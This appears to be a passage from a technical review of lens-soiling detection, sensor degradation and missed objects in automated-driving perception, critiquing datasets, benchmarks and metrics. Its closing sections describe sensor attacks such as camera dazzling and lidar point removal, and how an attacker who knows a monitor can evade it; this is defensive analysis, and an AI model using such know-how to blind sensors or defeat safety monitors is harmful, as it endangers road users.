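| Frame label | 1 | Small network, quick annotation | Warn the driver, clean the lens or stop using the camera |
| Tile label or coverage | 16 or more | Small network, rough outlines are enough | Clean the lens when enough of it is dirty, ignore some regions |
| Pixel label | About 1 million | Larger network, needs accurate outlines | Ignore or digitally repair an exact region |

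Valeo's cleaning system sprays warm water on the lens, and some systems also blow it dry. Each false alarm wastes water from a tank that someone has to refill, so a detector that controls the washer needs a low false positive rate. Missed dirt matters more when the same detector helps to decide whether an empty output is trustworthy, because an unnoticed patch of mud may hide a pedestrian, while a false alarm discards some usable view.

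Uřičář and colleagues recommend locating the dirt on a lens and disabling or distrusting only the affected regions of the picture. Switching off every function that uses the camera is simpler, but it wastes the clean regions. They warn, however, that a neural network combines information from across the picture, and that nobody had studied how dirt in one region affects its output elsewhere.

### SoilingNet and the first labelled images

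For SoilingNet, Uřičář and colleagues collected 76,448 images by taking every tenth frame from short videos. They used 45,868 for training and 15,291 for testing, and 48% of the images in each set were clean. To save computing power, they attached the soiling detector to a network that already detected objects and labelled road scenes, so all three tasks shared the first layers.

The network classified 99.8% of frames correctly when trained and tested on all four cameras. That figure needs caution because the results table covers 64,042 images, more than four times the stated test set, and the paper does not explain where the others came from. A second table, also for frame labels, gives a true positive rate of only 52% to 58% and a false positive rate of 14% to 16%, so the two tables are very unlikely to describe the same test.

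Such a network can depend heavily on the camera's position. In another experiment, a network trained only on images from the front and rear cameras classified 30% of all clean frames as dirty. It made almost no such errors on front and rear images, so nearly all of them must have come from the side cameras, where it wrongly flagged about 60% of the clean frames.

The tile results were weaker than the best frame results. Recall was at least 98.9% for every camera, but precision ranged from 59% for the front camera to 71% for the right one. The detector also often misclassified motion blur as transparent dirt.

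Valeo released part of its data in WoodScape, a public collection of fisheye images from cars in the United States, Europe and China. *WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes 5,000 images with soiling labels and a small network that scored 84.5% on them. The score is the average Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the network and the annotator share by the number that either used. If a frame contains both kinds of dirt and the network reports only the opaque kind, it scores 50% for that frame.

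### How much of each tile is dirty

Giving each tile a single label can hide a lot of dirt. Das and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns 47% to clean, 35% to opaque, 13% to semi-transparent and 5% to transparent. Clean has the largest share, so the system would not wash the lens, even though the three dirty classes add up to 53%.

TiledSoilingNet therefore estimates coverage, which for each class is:

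coverage = pixels of that class in the tile / all pixels in the tile

The four values for a tile add up to 1. The network does not have to reproduce the outline of every splash, because only the area matters. Das and colleagues report that the part of the network that calculates coverage runs about ten times faster than an equivalent part that labels pixels. Labelling pixels can still be fast enough for a car. Ravi Kumar (2021), in *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, reports designing real-time networks for several such tasks, including soiling.

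Das and colleagues used 105,987 images, taken half a second apart from video, and divided each one into 16 tiles. They measured the error in coverage as the root mean square error:

RMSE = √((1/*N*) × Σ(*t*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²)

Here *t*ᵢ is the annotated coverage of a class in tile *i*, *p*ᵢ is the network's estimate and *N* is the number of tiles. The error was about 0.1 for each class, or ten percentage points of coverage. That is accurate enough to control a washer but coarse for finding people. A tile in a picture of 1,280 by 800 pixels contains 64,000 pixels, so a tenth of it could be a patch 40 pixels wide and 160 high, which could cover a pedestrian.

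They also tested the network as a tile classifier, and it classified 87% of tiles correctly. It labelled only 0.8% of dirty tiles as clean and 9% of clean tiles as dirty. Most of its other errors mistook one kind of dirt for another. It recognised 58% of tiles with transparent dirt overall, but only 24% of those from the left camera. The researchers note that annotators also struggle to tell transparent dirt from semi-transparent dirt.

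Two kinds of error came from the scene. The network often mistook clouds for opaque dirt, which is a false alarm. It also classified areas that the sun had overexposed as opaque. Washing the lens would not help there, but a saturated region hides objects as effectively as mud does, so this second error would help a system that decides which regions to trust.

Das and colleagues also tried data augmentation, training on altered copies of the images, such as copies with different colours or added noise. This usually improves a network's performance on new images, but here it lowered the scores. They suspected that their scenes varied so little that a network could score well by memorising them.

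### Near-identical frames in the training and test sets

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found that this kind of memorising can raise test scores on the public WoodScape images. The images come in sequences, usually of seven or eight consecutive frames from one camera in one scene. The official division into 4,000 training and 1,000 test images splits these sequences, so frames from the same scene are in both sets, a problem known as data leakage.

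Leakage between training and test images is especially harmful when testing dirt detection, because dirt on the lens stays at the same pixels while the car moves. A network trained on six frames of a mud splash can memorize its position and outline, then reproduce them for the seventh frame without having learned what mud looks like.

When images are split at random, almost every test image from a sequence has a neighbour in the training set. If 80% of images go into the training set, the chance that a test image from a sequence of eight has none of its seven neighbours there is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000. If a network labels 98% of pixels correctly on splashes it has seen and 85% on new ones, it would score about 98% on such a test, which overstates how well it would handle a new splash on a driver's camera.

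The remedy is to keep all frames of a sequence in the same set. Beránek and colleagues did this in a new split with 4,503 training images and 497 test images. They do not report the same network's score on the old split, so their paper does not show how much the leakage had inflated earlier results. The Valeo papers on SoilingNet and TiledSoilingNet describe sets that do not overlap and have similar shares of each class, but they do not mention keeping the frames of a video together, so leakage may have inflated their scores too.

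Even the new test set provides less evidence than 497 independent images would, because it contains only about 66 sequences of seven or eight frames each. If a network's accuracy varied between sequences with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its average accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.2 points.

### Pixel labels compared with tile labels

Beránek and colleagues trained nine segmentation networks, which label every pixel, on the new split. The networks' accuracy ranged from 91.2% for DeepLabV3 to 94.0% for FPNet. The researchers compared these results with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet and concluded that segmentation is better.

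The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. Beránek and colleagues acknowledge that Valeo trained and tested TiledSoilingNet on its own, much larger collection. They also describe its tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues describe a grid of 4 by 4 tiles per image. The tile score therefore counts 16 decisions per frame, while the segmentation score counts about a million, one per pixel. To compare the methods fairly, someone would have to run both on the same images and convert the pixel labels to coverage per tile.

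The differences among the segmentation networks are also small. FPNet's accuracy stayed between 93.5% and 94.5% with five sizes of encoder, the part that extracts features from the picture, and between 93.0% and 94.4% with four ways of calculating the training error. Every mistake also lowers accuracy equally, so confusing transparent with semi-transparent dirt counts as much as labelling opaque mud as clear, although only the second mistake would make a hidden part of the road look visible.

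### Wrong and inconsistent labels

Beránek and colleagues also inspected the annotations by hand. They found obvious errors in 685 images, such as a polygon that stopped short of the dirt's edge. Another 519 had unclear boundaries between classes. About 1,375 were labelled inconsistently, with the same scene marked transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another. If these groups don't overlap, they make up just over half of the 5,000 images.

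To reduce the ambiguity, the researchers rewrote the definitions. Dirt is transparent if lines and shapes stay intact behind it, as with a little dust, and semi-transparent if objects are deformed but still distinguishable, as with thicker dust or water drops. One expert then removed problem images from the training and validation data in three steps, and the researchers retrained their five best networks on each version of the data.

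| Training data | Labelled pixels kept | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---|
| All images in the new split | 100% | Starting point |
| Without obvious errors | 82% | Similar |
| Also without unclear boundaries | 68% | Similar |
| Also without inconsistent classes | 32% | Clearly lower for most networks |

The networks thus needed only about two-thirds of the data to reach similar accuracy, and training was faster. The researchers attribute the drop in the last row to the small amount of data left. However, they did not clean the test labels. If a network correctly drew a boundary that the annotator had drawn wrongly, the test would count it as a mistake, so these results cannot show how much clean labels help.

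Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-based Semi-supervised Learning to Improve Noisy Soiling Annotations in Autonomous Driving*, used the combined predictions of several networks to find and correct poor labels instead of discarding the images. They report that a network trained on the corrected labels performed significantly better. Keeping the images in the training set may explain the different outcome.

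### Can synthetic dirt replace real dirt?

Images taken through dirty lenses are slow to collect and normally have no clean copy taken at the same moment. Software can add dirt to a clean image, which provides both versions and an exact map of the dirt. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) describes networks that generate random soiling patterns, and proposes using these patterns to measure how badly dirt affects other vision programs.

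Synthetic images can supplement real ones in training, but the gain in the SoilingNet experiments was small. Adding generated images raised the shared network's true positive rate from 55% to 58% and left its false positive rate at 14%. The generator also offered almost no control over the dirt it produced.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, which adds artificial damage to a public driving dataset with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. They measured the change in the camera images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

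| Sensor | Artificial damage | Severity | Average loss of SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt | Opacity 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.43, 0.73, 0.88 |
| Camera | Water and blur | Opacity 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.45 |
| Camera | Scratches | Mixed | 0.34 |
| Camera | WoodScape soiling patterns | Four strengths of blur | 0.07 |
| Radar | One radar off, missing points or position noise | Up to 99% of points, or noise of 0.1 to 2 m | – |
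| Lidar | Missing region, sector or random points | For example a 30°, 60° or 90° sector, or up to 99% of points | – |

They then ran three perception programs, each on a different task. SimpleBEV's score for marking vehicles fell by 28%, from 47.4 to 34.3. BEVCar's score for mapping the road layout fell by 15%, from 70.9 to 60.1, and BEVFusion's score for detecting objects fell by 14%, from 56.6 to 48.6. The paper does not state which type or severity of damage produced these figures. The detection score combines missed objects with false detections, so its fall does not show how many more objects BEVFusion missed.

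Some of the artificial damage clearly differs from real damage. The WoodScape patterns take their outlines from real dirt, but the software fills those outlines with a blur, so opaque mud becomes a faint haze. Randomly removing lidar points is meant to imitate fog or heavy rain, but it deletes near and distant points with equal probability. Real fog weakens distant echoes far more, as the earlier fog calculation showed. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their damage only approximates real degradation and that the extreme settings are stress tests.

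Real water is also hard to imitate. In an earlier experiment, other researchers dripped water onto one of two lenses. Uřičář and colleagues say that slow dripping does not reproduce rain hitting a lens hard. If artificial dripping misses something important, software that blends a picture of drops into an image may miss more, such as the way a drop flares when headlights strike it.

Synthetic sets can also bring back leakage between training and test data. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 kinds of damage at five severities to 10 driving scenarios. With the clean originals, this gives 610 clips and 78,080 frames, so each scenario appears 61 times. Anyone who trains and tests on this set has to keep all 61 versions of a scenario in the same split, which leaves 10 independent scenes.

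Synthetic dirt helps researchers find weaknesses and compare programs under identical damage. To estimate how often a detector misses pedestrians behind real mud, they need to test it with real mud, or at least check that synthetic dirt causes similar misses. None of these experiments includes that check.

### Video models that should notice a covered camera

Blind people who use a phone or smart glasses to describe their surroundings cannot see when a finger covers the lens, so silence from the assistant could mean a clear path or a useless picture. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models that combine language with video would warn them. The benchmark has 761 videos, including 530 that blind people recorded or shared.

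Two of its 21 warning tasks concern the camera. Camera Obstruction requires a warning when something partly blocks the view, and Camera Content Anomaly requires one when the picture is useless for another reason, such as overexposure or a camera pointed at the sky. The model has to respond within a marked interval without being asked. The score, out of 100, combines the share of events the model catches with the quality of its advice, which GPT-5 grades against a human answer.

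| Model | Blocked view: score | Blocked view: recall | Useless picture: score | Useless picture: recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 28.9 | 67.7% | 46.7 | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.1 | Not given | 63.6 | Not given |
| GPT-5 | 25.7 | Not given | 42.9 | Not given |
| LiveCC | 3.5 | 90.7% | 5.1 | 75.5% |

The best scores were 28.9 for a blocked view and 63.6 for a useless picture. A partial blockage is probably harder to notice because the rest of the picture still looks normal. InternVL3.5-4B reacted to about two-thirds of the blockages, which means that much of its low score comes from the poor advice it then gave.

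LiveCC had the highest recall for blockages because it describes the video almost continuously, so some of its output falls within nearly every marked interval. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem, but their main score does not separately penalise warnings outside those intervals. The benchmark therefore does not show how often a model would interrupt someone whose camera is fine.

The test was also harder for GPT-5 and Gemini, which received one frame at a time and could not check whether a dark patch stayed in the same place as the user moved. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Speed was also an obstacle. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond to 32 frames, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 6 metres in that time.

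### A dirty region and a missed object

A soiling detector shows where the lens is dirty, but it cannot show whether an object was there. On the quiet road from the earlier calculation, an object is present 10% of the time and the detector finds 95% of the objects in clear view. Suppose an accurate soiling map shows opaque mud over a fifth of the relevant view, and an object is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The probability of a miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and after an empty output the probability of an object is:

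0.10 × 0.24 / (0.10 × 0.24 + 0.90) ≈ 2.6%

With a clean lens it would be 0.55%. If there is an object, the probability that it is behind the mud is 0.2/0.24, or 83%. The map therefore shows which part of the road the car should treat as unknown, and finding out whether anything is there requires another sensor or washing the lens.

For transparent dirt, the calculation also depends on how many objects this particular detector finds through the blur. Without that number, we can say only that the result is between 0.55% and 2.6% if the same fifth of the view is blurred. The soiling images that Valeo used cannot be used to measure it because they have no object labels. Occluded nuScenes keeps the original object labels, so researchers could use it to measure recall separately for each kind and amount of artificial dirt.

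An object detector can also miss an object in an image without dirt, as in Zlotnikov and colleagues' experiments with replaced backgrounds, so a clean label doesn't guarantee that the detector will find what is there.

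## Experiments that degrade, remove or attack the input

Researchers can damage a good image instead of waiting for mud or darkness, then count the objects that the detector stops reporting. They can do this because the labels on the original image still show what is there. The same approach works for lidar, radar and the detector's own list of objects. Research on image classifiers, which assign a whole picture to a class, helps explain why a damaged image often produces an empty output.

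### Why unfamiliar images tend to produce a default answer

A neural network gives an answer for any image, including one unlike everything in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that this answer often moves towards a fixed value as the images become less familiar. The value is usually close to the best constant answer, the one that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input:

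*f*\* = the *f* that minimises (1/*N*) × Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct label of training example *i*, *N* is the number of examples and *L* is the loss, the formula that measures the error. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the best constant answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 60% of the training pictures show cats and 40% show dogs, that answer is 60% cat and 40% dog. For a squared-error loss, the best constant answer is the average label.

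The researchers used eight datasets, including everyday objects, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, with three loss functions. They tested the networks on altered or unusual versions, such as noisy pictures, sketches, blurred faces and lesions from patients in another country. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score is 0.5 if the classifier can't distinguish the two sets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Depending on the loss, they measured the distance between the network's outputs and the best constant answer with either the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, or the squared difference. The outputs generally moved closer to the best constant answer as the test sets became more unfamiliar.

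Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the unfamiliarity score. A test set of only one kind of training picture would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, even though the network might handle it well. For the product reviews, they also kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less certain about examples they misclassify, so this selection may have brought the outputs closer to the default.

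The researchers attribute this to signals shrinking inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights and adds constants called biases. The weights match patterns in the training images. An unfamiliar image fits them poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the result. They calculated the output that the biases alone would produce and found it close to the best single answer to give for every input. They observed the shrinking signal in small networks and in a larger one trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs.

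Not every alteration moved a network's outputs towards the default. When a network estimated people's ages, its outputs moved towards the default if the faces were blurred, but away from it if the researchers added impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. The network estimated higher ages for the noisy faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors, also moved a digit classifier's outputs away from the default.

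### From a default answer to an empty list

An object detector makes a similar decision at thousands of places in each image. Suppose it scores 10,000 locations, and on average ten of them contain an object. If it gives every location the same object probability *p*, its average cross-entropy loss is

−*q* × ln *p* − (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)

where *q* is the share of locations with an object, here 0.001. The loss is lowest at *p* = *q*, so the best constant answer is a 0.1% chance of an object, or in other words "background". If a ruined image pushed every location to this value, no candidate would come near a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5, and the output would be empty.

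This step is an inference, because Kang and colleagues tested no object detectors. It also depends on how the developers trained the detector. Many use a focal loss, which gives less weight to locations that the network already classifies well. A common version multiplies each location's loss by the square of its error, which raises the best constant answer in this example to about 7%. Others train on a selection of locations in which objects are over-represented. If a quarter of the selected locations contain an object, the best constant answer is 25%, and a low threshold no longer guarantees that the detector will report nothing.

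The classifier results are average outputs over many images, whereas a detector's list is empty only if its highest score stays below the threshold. One patch of noise that resembles a person is enough to produce a box, even if the detector defaults to background at the other 9,999 locations.

Kang and colleagues also showed that developers can choose a safer default. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is the best single answer to give for every image. As the images got noisier, these networks declined more often, while ordinary classifiers, which had no such option, kept naming classes.

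Degraded input is a worse problem for an object detector than for the ordinary classifier, because the detector's default output is probably "background" everywhere, which is also its output for a clear road. A detector could in principle learn a third output, besides "object" and "background", for regions it cannot classify reliably, with rewards that make this output the default. However, the experiments only tested classification of whole images.

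### When the output runs away instead

Some networks instead produce ever more extreme values as inputs move further outside the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) show this in *Exactness at Inference* with small networks that learned the function *x*² from examples between −3 and 3. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component whose output is zero or a straight line, fits a chain of straight segments to the curve. Outside the training range it extends the last segment, roughly 6*x* − 9. At *x* = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as *x* increases. A network built from sigmoid units, whose output levels off, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

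Rocha and colleagues accept the earlier findings and attribute the difference to the type of network. Classifiers express their answers as probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many networks contain normalisation layers that limit their internal signals. They therefore claim divergence only for networks that estimate an unbounded quantity and have no normalisation.

A detector's confidence score is limited to between 0 and 1, but a bad input could push it toward either end. The detector reports an object that does not exist if the network's internal value for "object" grows and the score approaches 1, and it reports nothing if the value falls and the score approaches 0. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that ReLU classifiers can become extremely confident on inputs far from the training data. Pixel values have a fixed range, however, so no camera image can be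 arbitrarily far from that data. A detector may also estimate an object's distance or size without an upper limit, and these estimates could diverge even while the confidence score stays reasonable.

Rocha and colleagues consider convergence to a constant more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion than a wildly wrong one. Few outputs are more plausible than an empty list. Theory does not establish how often a given kind of damage produces an empty list, so researchers have to measure this by running detectors on damaged images.

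### What average precision hides

The usual method is to apply a fixed set of corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at several strengths. ImageNet-C established this practice for image classification in 2019, and Michaelis and colleagues extended it to object detection in driving scenes. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three YOLO versions (9, 10 and 11) and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on corrupted COCO photographs. All four got steadily worse as the corruption became stronger. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compared a much larger set of detectors on COCO, but only at a single, medium corruption strength.

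Both tests measure performance by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision is the area under a class's precision-recall curve, which is traced by varying the confidence threshold, and mAP is the average over all classes. Like the detection score in the Occluded nuScenes test, mAP combines missed objects and false detections in one number, so it is a poor guide to what an empty output means.

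Suppose a set of images contains ten objects of one class. Detector A finds five of them and reports nothing else. Detector B finds all ten but also reports ten objects that don't exist, and when its detections are ranked by confidence, each real object comes just after a false one. A has a precision of 100% up to a recall of 50% and finds nothing beyond that. B has a precision of 50% at every level of recall, so both have an average precision of 0.5. An empty output from A would be weak evidence that nothing is there, while one from B would be strong evidence.

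The same image can produce both missed and extra detections. In an example from *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025), a geometric distortion made a detector miss a laptop and report a camera more than once. The detector's output would have omitted the laptop without being empty.

The effect of a corruption also depends on the original images. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested detectors for infrared cameras on two datasets, and noise did more harm on the dataset whose images were already of low quality. Loss of contrast also seemed especially harmful in infrared, where contrast is low to begin with. A ranking of corruptions by how much harm they do in colour photographs may therefore not hold for another type of camera.

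### Missed people in smoke, dust and darkness

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) comes closer to the question by testing detectors that look for missing people in drone images. Published results for this task come mostly from calm, clear days, while real searches often take place in storms, in smoke or at night. The benchmark applies nine kinds of damage, each at three strengths, to two public image collections. One contains very large aerial photographs of wilderness, and the other contains frames from lower-altitude videos of actors playing injured or lost people. Three detectors are tested on the clean and damaged versions of both collections, which makes 168 test conditions.

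Many earlier benchmarks number their severities without saying what the numbers mean. Here, each level corresponds to a measured or calculated quantity:

| Damage | Quantity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low light | Light remaining | 33% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Smoke | Light from the scene that gets through | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| Dust | Light from the scene that gets through | 65% | 42% | 24% |
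| Sun glint on water | Saturated pixels | 1.2% | 1.8% | 19% |
| Standing water | Image area covered | 8% | 22% | 39% |

The researchers chose each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, as an operator in the field would have to. They counted a person as found if the detector's box overlapped the marked box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

At the strongest level of low light, all three detectors had a recall of exactly zero on both collections. The choice of threshold did not cause this, because mAP, which considers all thresholds, also collapsed. Repeating the training from different random starting points made no difference. The level corresponds to dim dusk, not complete darkness, and the average brightness of the images was still about 12% of the maximum. Such a camera would count as degraded by its image statistics, but it was no more useful to these three detectors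 than a blinded one.

Simulated darkness could differ from real darkness, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also used 300 drone images taken at night. The detector found two of the 759 people in them, a recall of about 0.3%. In the earlier example of the quiet road, where an object is present 10% of the time, an empty output from a detector with this recall would lower the probability of an object only from 10% to 9.98%.

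Rain did far less harm. On the video frames, each detector lost at most 11% of the recall it had on clean images. At the strongest level, smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the whole image to almost the same value (0.048 and 0.049) and let through similar amounts of light. Yet YOLOv11 found 39.1% of the people in one of them and only 5.8% in the other. On the quiet road, with no other cause of blindness, an empty output would lower the probability of an object to 6.3% in the first case and 9.5% in the second. A monitor that measured only the contrast of the whole frame would treat the two conditions as equal.

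The researchers took people whom a detector had found in both the clean and the damaged image and compared the two boxes. The boxes in the damaged image mostly stayed on the right person. Damage therefore tended to make people disappear from the output instead of moving their boxes. An operator who relies on the boxes can't tell when one is missing, although they could spot a misplaced one.

This comparison separates missed people from misplaced boxes but does not cover false detections. In the two tests described earlier that do, synthetic fog mainly caused a detector to miss drones and added few false detections, and YOLOv11 kept a high precision on road images with poor quality scores. All these results are consistent with networks defaulting to "background", but none of the tests examined the networks' internal signals to check whether that was the cause.

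Further training on damaged images helped only a little. After training on the two milder levels of low light, the detectors' recall at the strongest level rose by 6 to 19 percentage points, but their performance in other conditions fell by amounts that varied between detectors. The gain did not carry over to the real night images. Developers who test only with the simulation they used for training could easily miss this.

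The numbers apply to small figures seen from the air, and a pedestrian close to a car is much larger in the image. Even the two aerial collections are hard to compare, because the simulated motion blur grows with the size of the frame. At the strongest level, the blur is 100 pixels long in the large photographs and 16 in the video frames, although most people are about the same size in pixels in both.

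### A toolkit for inserting sensor faults

Image corruptions cover only part of what can go wrong with a vehicle's sensors. The fault-insertion program by Possenti and colleagues covers more, with 94 routines in five categories:

| Category | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hardware | Ageing laser, dead pixels | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Fog, mud on the window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
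| Calibration | Sensor knocked out of position | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Late or missing data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

The synergistic category covers faults that interact. For example, an unsteady scanning mechanism and fog can both leave gaps in lidar data. Together they can create moving blind spots that are difficult to tell from normal variation in the scene, so a check designed for either fault alone may not detect them.

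Most routines have four levels, from mild to extreme. A few faults, such as a crashed driver program, have no levels because they are either present or absent. One routine delays the data by one, two, four or eight frames. The longest delay is 0.8 seconds for the camera and the lidar, which record ten frames a second, and 2 seconds for the radar, which records four. A car at 90 kilometres per hour travels 20 metres in 0.8 seconds and 50 metres in 2 seconds, so a pedestrian could step into the road during the delay without appearing in the data.

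The program inserts faults in bursts, which are runs of consecutive faulty frames. Effects such as interference change from frame to frame, but a crack or a patch of dirt keeps the same shape throughout a burst, which matters for monitors that look for dirt at fixed pixels. Each frame's label gives the fault, its category, the affected part of the sensor, the severity and the random numbers needed to recreate the frame. Because the faults come in labelled bursts, researchers can also measure how many frames a monitor takes to catch each kind.

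Possenti and colleagues did not carry out such a measurement. They show one example per category and sensor, at the second-highest severity level. They say that for some of the lidar and radar pictures they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. They also have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so "severe" mud in the program need not correspond to any particular amount of mud on a car. They advise reading results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures, and ask developers to validate monitors on real degraded data.

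When a lidar routine in the program adds false points, it leaves two of their data fields undefined so that researchers can identify the points later. A neural network that receives these fields could learn to recognise the undefined values and score almost perfectly without learning anything about the fault. Anyone who trains a monitor with the program should therefore fill the fields with realistic values or leave them out before training.

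### Removing objects from the list

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the information that the perception system passes to the program controlling the car, and left the sensor data unchanged. This shows how a missed object affects the driving, whatever caused the miss. They ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, 8,695 of them without errors and 9,661 with one of six types of error.

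Missed detections, blind regions, delayed information, objects displaced by an angle, and phantom objects each significantly increased the odds of a collision. The sixth type of error, a gradual shift in an object's position, brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not make collisions significantly more frequent.

The result for phantom objects matters for the design of monitors because it shows a risk in assuming that an object is present whenever an absence of detections is doubtful. A system that did this, as the threshold adjustment of Kees and colleagues does for a ruined image, would replace collisions caused by missed objects with collisions caused by phantom ones. However, the simulations cover one kind of junction and one way of controlling the car, and a vehicle that slowed down gently in response to a possible object might do better.

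### Language models that answer without a usable picture

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, can give plausible answers that aren't based on the image. DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark by Xie, Kong and colleagues, tested 12 of these models on questions about road scenes. The models received clean images, images corrupted in various ways, or only the text of the question. When the image was degraded or missing, they often relied on general knowledge and hints in the question to produce a plausible answer.

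Testing a model without an image shows how much of its score depends on the picture. Suppose a test asks what the car should do next in 100 scenes, and the correct answer is "continue at the same speed" in 70 of them. A model that always gives this answer scores 70% with no image. If another model scores 75% on clean images and 72% on corrupted ones, corruption removes three of the five percentage points that the picture adds to that 70%. Without the no-image score for comparison, the model would seem to cope well with corruption.

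Both failures may have a similar origin. With little usable input, a detector probably defaults to "background" because most locations in its training images were background. A language model may similarly default to a typical sentence about a typical road. This comparison is also an inference. In practice, the detector returns an empty list, while the language model may describe a clear road in convincing detail.

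This makes such a model less useful for checking an empty output. If it describes the road as clear whenever it has no usable image, its answer is no more informative than the empty output of a blinded sensor. Developers can test for this by replacing the image with a uniformly grey one and repeating the question. They can also change the scoring so that a wrong answer scores lower than "I can't see". If both score zero, guessing is always at least as good as reporting a problem. Kang and colleagues used rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Under these rewards, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, because at 80% the expected reward for answering is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

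### Deliberate blinding and missing laser points

An attacker can interfere directly with a car's sensors to make it overlook an object. Nascimento and colleagues cite published attacks on lidar, on systems that combine several sensors, and on the correction of lidar data for the car's own movement. They note that different attacks can lead to the same few errors, such as false objects, missed objects and objects in the wrong place. It is therefore hard to tell from a detector's output whether an attack, dirt or the weather caused an error.

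An attack that dazzles a camera turns some or all of the image's pixels white. If the camera responds by shortening its exposure, the rest of the image becomes darker. The detector is likely to report nothing in the affected areas, as with low sun. The checks for low sun also apply here, and they should detect a crude attack about as often as they detect equally strong sunlight.

When an attack removes an object's lidar points, too few may remain for the detector to form a candidate, and it then reports no object in that direction. A program that treats the absence of points as free space would make the same error. An occupancy grid that follows the rule described earlier would not, because it marks space as free only if a laser beam has passed through it and returned an echo from something farther away.

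Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead, blocking a lidar beam that would otherwise reach the road at 52 metres. If the pedestrian were absent, the lidar would receive an echo from 52 metres. If an attack removes the pedestrian's points, there is no echo from either distance, and the space stays unknown. To make the space appear free, the attacker would also have to create false road echoes at the right distances.

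This check would raise many false alarms if it treated every hole as an attack, because wet tarmac and dark surfaces leave similar holes in the lidar data in ordinary traffic. Comparing the lidar with another sensor, as described earlier, can reduce the number of false alarms.

Nascimento and colleagues insert their errors after the detector, so their simulations cannot measure how often any of these checks would raise a warning. To measure that, researchers have to attack the sensor data while the monitor is running. The warning rate they find depends on how much the attacker knows about the monitor.

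### Why an attacker who adapts is harder to detect than mud

A monitor that detects most random damage, such as mud on a lens, can still miss every deliberate attack. Suppose 100 equally likely patterns of damage would each hide a pedestrian, and a monitor always detects 95 of them and never detects the other five. In a test with random mud, it catches 95% of the dangerous cases. An attacker who knows how the monitor works uses one of the other five patterns, and the detection rate falls to zero.

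Let *w*(*x*) be the probability that the monitor raises a warning for damage *x*. A test with natural dirt measures the average of *w*(*x*) over the kinds of dirt that occur. The monitor's performance against an adapting attacker depends instead on the lowest value of *w*(*x*) among the kinds of damage that the attacker can produce and that hide the object. A large test set makes the average more precise but may not contain the worst case.

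The adversarial images of Kang and colleagues show how such a worst case can arise. Ordinary damage to the input tends to shrink the signals inside a network, so a monitor could warn when they become unusually small. In a classifier of handwritten digits, however, the adversarial images produced larger signals than the originals, so this monitor would have missed them. An attacker who knows about the monitor can also aim for signals of normal size.

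Timing also favors the attacker. Mud can stay on the lens for minutes, but an attack may last only as long as the car takes to pass one place, so a monitor that waits several seconds before warning may respond too late.

Timing also breaks an assumption in the earlier calculation for the quiet road, where blindness was equally likely with and without an object. An attacker has a reason to act only when there is something to hide. If the sensor is still blinded 1% of the time overall, but only when an object is present, then 10% of encounters with an object happen with a blinded sensor. The probability of an object after many empty frames then levels off at

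0.10 × 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

instead of 0.11%, assuming that a healthy system's misses are independent. The sensor is blinded no more often than before, yet a long series of empty frames leaves ten times as much risk.

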